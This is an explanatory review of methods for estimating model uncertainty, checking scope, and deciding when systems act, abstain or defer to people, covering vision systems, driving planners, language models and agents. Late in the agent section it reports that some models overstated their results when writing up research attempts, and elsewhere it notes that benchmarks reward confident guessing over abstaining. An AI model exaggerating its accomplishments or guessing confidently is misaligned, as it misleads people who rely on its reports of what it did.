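An input may meet every written condition and look ordinary, yet leave the model without the features it needs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, call such an input "out-of-model-scope". They note that EASA's guidance lists the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as things to monitor in operation. Engineers have established methods for monitoring the input and output, but hardly any for the representation.

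Their network finds the four corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach, so that an aircraft can work out its position. Errors of more than two pixels can put the position off by hundreds of metres. The check works as follows:

1. The network divides the picture into 256 patches and represents each one as 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm finds 512 patterns in these numbers, such that a weighted sum of only eight patterns closely approximates any one patch.
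3. The training pictures come from four sources with different visual styles, including a flight simulator and satellite images. Patterns that occur about equally often in all four count as content, such as runway edges. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources count as style, such as a colour palette.
4. For a new picture, the program combines the patches that matter most to the prediction and notes which patterns are present.
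5. A simple classifier turns that list into a probability that the picture is in scope.

The classifier is:

P(in scope) = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

Here aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Because b can't be positive, a picture without any of the patterns is out of scope by default. Each pattern present can only raise the probability that the picture is in scope.

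The classifier needed only 34 of the 512 patterns to reach an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those were content patterns. An inspector can also see which expected patterns were missing, which a distance score does not show.

The test was easy, though, because the out-of-scope pictures were pieces cut from the same images so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the check can detect whether a runway is in view, a much easier task than recognising a runway with unfamiliar markings. Even with an AUROC of 0.96, catching 95% of out-of-scope pictures would mean wrongly flagging about a fifth of the in-scope ones, on the bell-curve assumption used above.

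The division into content and style is also rough. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four sources showed clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies would count as content. They also compared a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. Both relied on content patterns for about 80% of their predictions, but their average errors were 4.4 and 7.4 pixels respectively, so relying mostly on content patterns doesn't guarantee accuracy.

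### Experience with similar cases

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, estimate the competence of a trajectory planner, the part of a driverless car that chooses its path. They describe each traffic scene as a graph of lanes, crossings, vehicles and the relations between them. A program searches the graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead, and counts how many training scenes contain the same combination. The score for a scene s is:

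competence(s) = coverage(s) × (1 − complexity(s))

Coverage is the number of examples of a scene divided by a number chosen as sufficient, capped at 1. Complexity, also between 0 and 1, is the average of three measures: the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the demands of other road users given their distance and the car's speed. Competence is coverage multiplied by one minus complexity. If 2,000 examples are considered sufficient, a scene with 500 examples and a complexity of 0.4 has a competence of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

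The program found the car entering, leaving or on a roundabout in only 508 of about 179,000 scenes from Singapore. It found none of the nine patterns in another 5,457 scenes. Braat and colleagues show one scene without a match, in which the car appears to be in a parking lot.

The competence score predicted failure poorly when Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. Its correlation with four measures of error was between −0.09 and −0.10. Higher competence therefore went with lower error, and the relationship was statistically significant, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in error. Paths that ended more than two metres from the right place became more common as competence rose from the lowest values to the middle ones. One low-competence scene only required the car to stay stopped behind another vehicle, which the planner did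 correctly.

The weak result is not very surprising, because the formula measures exposure and difficulty but doesn't use any data on how well the planner performed. A model can be trained on thousands of examples of something and still be bad at it. Grouping test cases by type and recording each group's error rate would be a more direct check.

### The uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that surrounds a finished model and needs no access to its internals. The wrapper includes a scope check and divides uncertainty into three parts: model fit, which covers errors the model makes even under good conditions; input quality; and scope compliance.

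For input quality, the wrapper uses signals such as rain sensor readings or the distance to an object. A decision tree sorts test cases by these signals into groups with similar error rates. Engineers then measure each group's error rate on fresh data and, to allow for chance, use an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence. Groß and colleagues describe two ways to check the scope. The wrapper can test fixed boundaries, such as limits on GPS position, or measure similarity to the development data. SafeML's continuous score could provide that similarity measure.

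The formula for combining the parts is:

u = q(1 − s) + s

Here q is the chance of an error within the scope, given the input quality, and s is the chance that the case is outside the scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of out-of-scope cases, so Kläs and Sembach assume that every answer to such a case is wrong.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a network that reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations. A wrapper around the network puts an upper bound on the chance that the report is wrong. The bound is 0.2% on a dry day in Germany, 1.7% in heavy rain at the same place, and 100% when the GPS position is in New York, which is outside the model's range.

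The formula also shows how much scope matters when the tolerated error is small. In an example by Kläs and colleagues, a car may miss at most 2 in 1,000 stop signs without a warning. If 0.5 in 1,000 cases are out of scope, the model's error rate in testing must stay below about 1.5 in 1,000. That limit rises to 2.5 in 1,000 if the car also has a runtime check that catches at least 30% of the missed signs and a GPS check that detects 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the out-of-scope cases. But if 1 in 1,000 test labels could be wrong, the limit drops back to 1.5 in 1,000, even with both checks.

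Decision trees make uncertainty estimates easy to inspect, but the estimates can change suddenly from one group to the next. A pedestrian at 15.1 metres can fall into a different group from one at 14.9 metres and get a very different uncertainty. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried five smoother methods. All of them reduced the jumps, but they also made the estimates slower to compute and less transparent.

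A moving car also takes several pictures of the same sign. If each of two pictures has a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are wrong, which is too low if dirt on the lens spoils both. Groß and colleagues therefore give the wrapper information about the whole series, such as its length and the share of pictures on which the network gave the same answer.

The wrapper's scope check is easy to neglect. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, the wrapper's developers applied it to blood-cell classification and built no scope check because all the samples came from the intended range. The samples were from 100 healthy donors, but such a system might later have to analyse blood from sick patients, and those could be the cases that need the check. The developers suggest basing a check on age, sex or the usual range of the measurements.

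### Unfamiliarity or expected error?

Most of these methods measure how unfamiliar a case is, but the usual concern is whether the model will get it wrong. Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. In their experiments, excellent results at detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the best monitor for catching errors. They also called their aim out-of-model-scope detection, but they meant finding any input on which the model errs, whatever its internal features. Their argument is strong because models often handle unfamiliar cases well, as the planner behind the stopped vehicle did, and also make mistakes on familiar ones, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss.

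Predicting errors requires examples of errors. Farhad and colleagues had to create theirs with artificial fog and frost, and the resulting estimates were less reliable for other effects. For a truly new kind of case, a figure for expected error is a guess, however precise it looks. Outside the intended range, a correct answer may not be enough. A network intended for roads signed in kilometres per hour can read a 50 sign perfectly in New York, but the limit there is in miles per hour.

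The system should therefore use expected error to decide which cases to hand to a person, if there are labelled results to estimate it from. If there are none, unfamiliarity is a reason to hand the case over. A clinic that at first sends a new scanner's exams to doctors could let the software clear some of them once the clinic has measured the error rate. This takes time, because a small sample leaves the rate uncertain. With 23 of 35 cancers flagged on the Philips scanner, the true share of cancers flagged could plausibly be anywhere from half to four-fifths.

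## How language models and agents judge their own reliability

A mammogram classifier has a short list of possible answers and scores each one. A language model can answer almost any question, and it can word the answer in many ways. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities measure how likely the text is, not whether the finished answer is true. Researchers have several ways to estimate the chance that it is true, which differ mainly in how much computation and access to the model they need.

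### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the model's probability for that exact text. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities, but the product depends heavily on length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, while 20 such tokens give 0.36, even if the longer answer only adds padding. Averaging over the tokens reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The model also spreads the probability of a correct answer over all the ways to phrase it.

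Neither problem arises when the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards for its answers, can reduce this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning. Another obstacle is that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out.

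### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

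Models that state the same confidence can differ considerably in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models an easy quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Sánchez also asked six models about financial documents. Their accuracy was 83% to 89% when the folder held only the relevant files, and fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when it also held all the other files. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This part of the study had only 41 questions, and several of its conclusions depend on the grading rule.

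In a variant called P(True), the model first answers the question, then receives the question and its own answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The estimate is the probability it gives to the token "True". The Anthropic researchers found that the method worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

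Language models have trouble predicting the properties of their own answers because they cannot run themselves to find out. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict whether a question would be difficult for them and whether they would refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones were not consistently better.

### Semantic entropy

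A model with no firm basis for an answer tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Counting different texts would exaggerate the disagreement, since a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts meanings instead:

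1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Use a language model to group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups from their shares of the answers.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" eight times, in eight different wordings:

| Meanings of the eight answers | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Entropy over meanings (bits) |
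|---|---|---|
| Canberra 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 2 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Canberra 2, Sydney 2, Melbourne 2, Perth 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the middle row, the groups have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits. The entropy over wordings is 3 bits in every row, so it can't distinguish the rows.

If a model is asked for Australia's capital eight times and answers "Sydney" each time, the entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. An ensemble can make the same kind of consistent error when its members share a gap in their training data. Varied answers can also have a harmless cause, such as a question with two valid readings. The user can resolve this uncertainty by clarifying the question, whereas missing knowledge has to be looked up.

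Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when a model works through many steps. Ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. Some actions, such as sending an email, are not safe to repeat to see whether the result varies. Deciding whether two actions are equivalent is also harder than deciding whether two sentences are.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers collect the activations for many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Moule Lin and colleagues, cites evidence that probes can separate questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could answer. The activations therefore contain information about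 the source of uncertainty that the output alone does not reveal. But a probe requires labelled answers to train on and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to customers.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for why models give confident wrong answers. The first part concerns the initial training on text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because a model that generates text can also serve as a classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that

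error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier can't recognise the right date for someone missing from the training data. Each person also has 364 wrong dates, which makes |V|/|E| small. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can make fewer errors than this by answering "I don't know", but then it no longer imitates its training text closely, and δ is large.

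The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contained made-up facts.

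They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, so the model should abstain on the second. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up facts has little influence if all the prominent ones reward guessing.

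The argument shows that the incentive encourages overconfidence, but not how much of the models' overconfidence it causes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers can also come from poor models, errors in the training data and unfamiliar questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also change the reward during training. Mehul Damani and colleagues added a calibration reward to reinforcement learning in 2025. A simple reward of this kind has the model state a confidence c with its answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence:

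reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading it earns 0.3 on average whatever confidence it states. Under the new rule, stating 100% earns −0.4 on average and stating 30% earns 0.09, the highest possible value for that answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, stated at 80%, earns 0.64. The reward therefore still favours the better answer while making false certainty costly.

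Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey other training methods. One teaches a model to abstain when it is uncertain and then restores the general abilities that this training weakened. Another changes the loss to reward the model for being uncertain about predictions that turn out wrong. They also describe a trade-off in which methods with good average calibration often struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When a program has to choose among ten candidate answers, that separation matters more than accurate percentages.

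### From single steps to a whole task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Its full sequence of steps on one task is called a trajectory. Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step does not determine the chance that the trajectory succeeds.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any failed step ruins the task. The result depends on how the failures overlap:

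- If no two failures ever fall in the same run, 20 × 2% = 40% of runs fail and 60% succeed.
- If the failures are independent, 0.98²⁰ = 67% of runs succeed.
- If all the failures fall in the same runs, only 2% of runs fail and 98% succeed.

A confidence of 98% at every step is calibrated in each of these situations. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(success) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₂₀

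where qₜ is the chance that step t succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. These chances are hard to estimate for late steps, because few runs get that far without an error.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues measured how much errors cluster in the same runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. A planning program calculated the distance to the goal after every action, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Multiplying underestimated the agent's reliability because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

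Multiplying the confidence an agent states at each step can increase calibration error, because overconfidence compounds. When Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, the calibration error was 36 to 53 points for whole chains, compared with 16 to 20 points for single questions.

Real agents can also recover from a failed step, for example by retrying a search, and then neither calculation applies. The alternative is to estimate directly how likely the whole task is to succeed and compare that estimate with the outcome.

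### Stated confidence against a step count

Lin and colleagues had four models estimate, at every step of a task, their chance of eventually succeeding. Two models answered 300 questions that required looking up several articles, with at most six steps per question. The other two did 512 and 416 runs in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per run. The researchers compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

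The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, for early and late steps. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps | Better at ranking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear winner |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 | +60.8 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −11.7 | +42.0 | Step count |
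| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30.1 | +83.2 | Step count |

Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps a run took. In the household tasks, the step count was informative because failing runs tended to use all 50 steps, while successful ones finished early. The Llama model's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so its AUROC was 0.29, which is worse than guessing.

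All four models were overconfident late in their runs, and averaging across steps can hide this. The first Qwen model's overall calibration error was 12.5 points, which averaged underconfidence at the start with much larger overconfidence at the end. Recalibrating on all the steps together cut the overall error to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

Part of the drift occurs because successful runs finish early. Most runs that reach step 45 are failing, so an agent that repeated the same estimate throughout would look increasingly overconfident. But the agent could have accounted for the step number, as the baseline did. The evidence for long tasks comes from two small models, and Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 steps, so the size of the effect in current frontier agents is uncertain.

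In household runs that contained an error, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that mistaken action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) ended in success, because undoing the damage used up too many steps.

Token probabilities have not done much better. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as customer service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated telephone company, and averaged three measures over each conversation:

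| Measure | Range of AUROC for predicting the outcome |
|---|---|
| Probability of the tokens written | 0.47–0.65 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.47–0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52–0.69 |

Many of these values are close to what guessing would produce, perhaps partly because uncertainty is averaged. An agent that is unsure which flight a customer wants can ask and then confidently book the right one, but its early uncertainty still raises the average. The agent's token probabilities also do not directly measure errors in the information it gets from the customer or the database.

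### Forecasting success before starting

An agent that could tell which tasks it would fail could decline them before using resources on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

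Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of completing, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so the problem was inaccurate forecasting.

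Models did not reliably get better at forecasting their own success as they saw more of the work. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new forecast after every tool call on longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 harder tasks, which typically involved changes to several files. They had a second copy of the same model estimate the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code:

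| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model raised its estimate from 45% to 82% after seeing code that did not work.

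In checks made during the task, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. This seems to conflict with the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found. However, Lin and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer, and the models and tasks also differed.

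Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Current models on research problems

In the most recent test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled 9 of them, or 10%, in about three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time.

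Some of this gap probably comes from how the problems were selected. A model that picks the problems it rates most promising tends to pick those it has overrated, so its forecasts for problems someone else chose might be less inflated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction of a problem for a nearly complete proof.

The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited computing time would do better to start with the problems the model rated highest, but should not expect it to solve three-quarters of them.

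Models can also exaggerate what they have already done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their results when they wrote up their attempts to invent a new training method.

### Correcting an agent's estimates

A reviewing model is less overconfident when it is asked to look for problems rather than to approve the work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for bugs before giving its confidence estimate, the calibration error fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. GPT's estimates fell equally on both, and recalibrating them on past results worked much better, reducing the error to 1 point.

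In the question-answering test by Lin and colleagues, recalibration with only 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three-quarters of the time. But more labels did not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. Recalibration brought the Llama model's calibration error almost to zero by giving nearly every run the same low chance of success, like the cancer program that reports a 0.7% risk for everyone.

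Distinguishing successes from failures more accurately requires new information about the run. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a small second model reads a programming agent's trajectory and scores its reasoning and its actions separately. Before the agent carries out its next action, a simple formula converts the scores into the probability that the action will work. The method requires no access to the agent's internals. Using the estimate to screen actions cut the share of failed calls by 6 to 8 percentage points and average token use by 14% to 19%.

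## Choosing between acting, abstaining and asking

Whether a system should act, abstain or ask for help depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, how much time or money help would take, and how much help would improve the result. Knowing that an agent has a 70% chance of success is therefore not enough to decide whether it should attempt a task, just as knowing that the risk of cancer is 0.1% is not enough to decide whether software should clear an exam.

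### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's reject rule compares expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer only if

1 − p < c

If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c = 0.2, the system answers when its probability of being correct, p, is above 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case is on.

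In screening, missing a disease is much worse than having a doctor read a healthy patient's exam. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 500 and a doctor's reading as a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is p, clearing the exam has an expected loss of 500p, while sending it to a doctor who never misses a disease has a loss of 1. The software should therefore clear the exam only if 500p < 1, which means p < 0.2%.

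If the doctor misses one diseased woman in ten, a reading costs 1 + 0.1 × 500p on average. The condition becomes

500p < 1 + 50p, or p < 1/450 ≈ 0.22%

The threshold rises because a doctor who can make mistakes is slightly less useful. If the doctor also calls back 5% of healthy women, at 10 units per callback, the threshold rises to about 0.33%.

People have to choose these costs, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the costs are usually unknown in practice. Valuing a missed disease at 1,000 units instead of 500 would halve the threshold. The cost of asking can also vary from case to case. A reading at night, for example, might cost more than one during the day. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this variation.

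The rule also assumes that the probability is right. Suppose the model reports a risk of 0.1% for a group of exams whose true risk is 0.5%. The average costs per exam, with a doctor who misses one in ten, are:

| Decision | Cost if the risk were 0.1% | Cost at the true risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the exam | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Send it to a doctor | 1.05 | 1.25 |

When the model reports a risk of 0.1% and the true risk is 0.5%, the software clears the exam, and the expected loss is twice what it would be if a doctor read it. Among 10,000 such exams, the software clears 50 women who have the disease, compared with the 10 implied by the model's estimate and the 5 that doctors would have missed. The opposite mistake, reporting 0.5% when the truth is 0.1%, adds only 0.55 units of expected loss per exam. If the true risk were 0.2%, double the model's estimate, clearing the exam would still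 be the right decision. Accuracy therefore matters most near the threshold, especially for cases whose true risk is just above it.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Giorgio Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. They proposed using a separate rejection threshold for each class instead.

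### Risk-coverage curves

Even if a model's probabilities are wrong, its ranking of cases by uncertainty may still be good. Engineers can then sort labelled test cases from least to most uncertain and measure, at each possible cut-off, the error rate among the cases the system would decide. Plotting this error rate against the automation rate gives a risk-coverage curve. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this error rate the selective risk.

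Suppose a clinic has 10,000 old exams that include 70 cancers. The table shows what would have happened at four cut-offs, assuming the costs above and, for simplicity, a doctor who misses no cancers.

| Exams cleared | Automation rate | Cancers missed | Error rate among cleared exams | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30% | 1 | 0.03% | 7,500 |
| 6,000 | 60% | 6 | 0.10% | 7,000 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 16 | 0.20% | 10,000 |
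| 10,000 | 100% | 70 | 0.70% | 35,000 |

Chow's threshold of 0.2% applies to the riskiest exam that the software clears, not to the average one. If the software clears 8,000 exams, the average error rate is 0.2%, but the 2,000 exams added since the previous row contain 10 cancers, a rate of 0.5%, so doctors should read those 2,000.

The table also shows diminishing returns. Sending the 2,000 riskiest exams to doctors prevents 54 misses, sending the next 2,000 prevents 10 more, and sending the next 3,000 prevents 5 more. Chow derived this pattern for the general case, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts.

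Researchers often compare models by the area under the whole curve of error rate against automation rate, a measure described in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026). A smaller area is better, but it includes automation rates that nobody would use. The measure also doesn't work for language models that learned to abstain during training, because they have a single automation rate instead of an adjustable threshold. To compare such a model with a method that has a threshold, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold to match the model's automation rate and then compares the error rates.

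### Selective prediction with a guaranteed limit

A curve drawn from one set of test cases may look good by luck. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published a method for keeping the error rate among answered cases below a target with high probability, an aim that *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) sets alongside conformal guarantees. In outline, such a method works like this:

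1. Run the model on labelled cases that are new to it.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the cases the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with the chosen confidence.
4. Of the thresholds whose limit is below the target, pick the one with the highest automation rate.

In the screening example, 6 misses among 6,000 cleared exams give an upper limit on the miss rate of just under 0.2% with 95% confidence, which is good enough if the clinic chose this threshold beforehand. If it tried all four thresholds on the same exams, one might pass by luck, so each needs a stricter test. At 98.75% confidence, the limit for the 6,000 exams is about 0.24%, and the threshold fails. Even with no misses, a limit of 0.2% at 95% confidence requires about 1,500 cleared exams.

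*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains that this guarantee covers the share of wrong answers among those the system gives, whereas set coverage counts every case. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. If the cases may be changing, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) recomputes the limit from a random sample of recent cases that people have labelled.

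A system can also easily meet a limit on errors by abstaining on almost every case, a weakness that *FairlyUncertain* (2024) stresses. A claimed error rate therefore means little unless the automation rate is reported with it.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule can allow for a doctor's average error rate, but doctors are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer trains a system to estimate the person's chance of being right on each case as well as its own. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard loss:

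loss = (1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × [person is wrong]

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides, and each bracket counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. The best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the model is 70% sure but the doctor gets only 60% of such cases right, the model should decide. If the model is 95% sure and the doctor gets 99% right, it should defer. A threshold on the model's confidence alone would put these two cases the wrong way round. (The basic loss treats the doctor's time as free, but designers can add a cost for it.)

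A common way to train a system to defer to a person is to add "defer" to its list of classes. The loss is lower when the network gives "defer" a high probability on training cases that the person got right. This method requires a record of the person's answers, which many organisations don't have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability among the problems its theory doesn't cover.

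Most evaluations simulate the person's answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real answers from up to ten radiologists who read 324 chest X-rays with and without AI help. Radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Classic learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, it deferred 38.2% of cases and accuracy rose to 97.5%.

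The result is promising but comes from a small collection, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader. The system did equally well when given only the name of the disease, so most of the gain seems to come from learning which reader is best for each disease rather than from judging individual images.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and defers less when performance drops. It beat versions that ignore time, but only with simulated experts, and it needs someone to check the person's answers soon afterwards. Asking is also less worthwhile when many cases are already waiting, and *To Defer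 or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in its model.

Which cases a system defers can affect the accuracy of the person who receives them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the rare class. At an automation rate of 90%, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rare cases. This is mostly good for a clinic, because doctors should see the sick patients. But the person may also receive a very different mix of cases from the one they expect.

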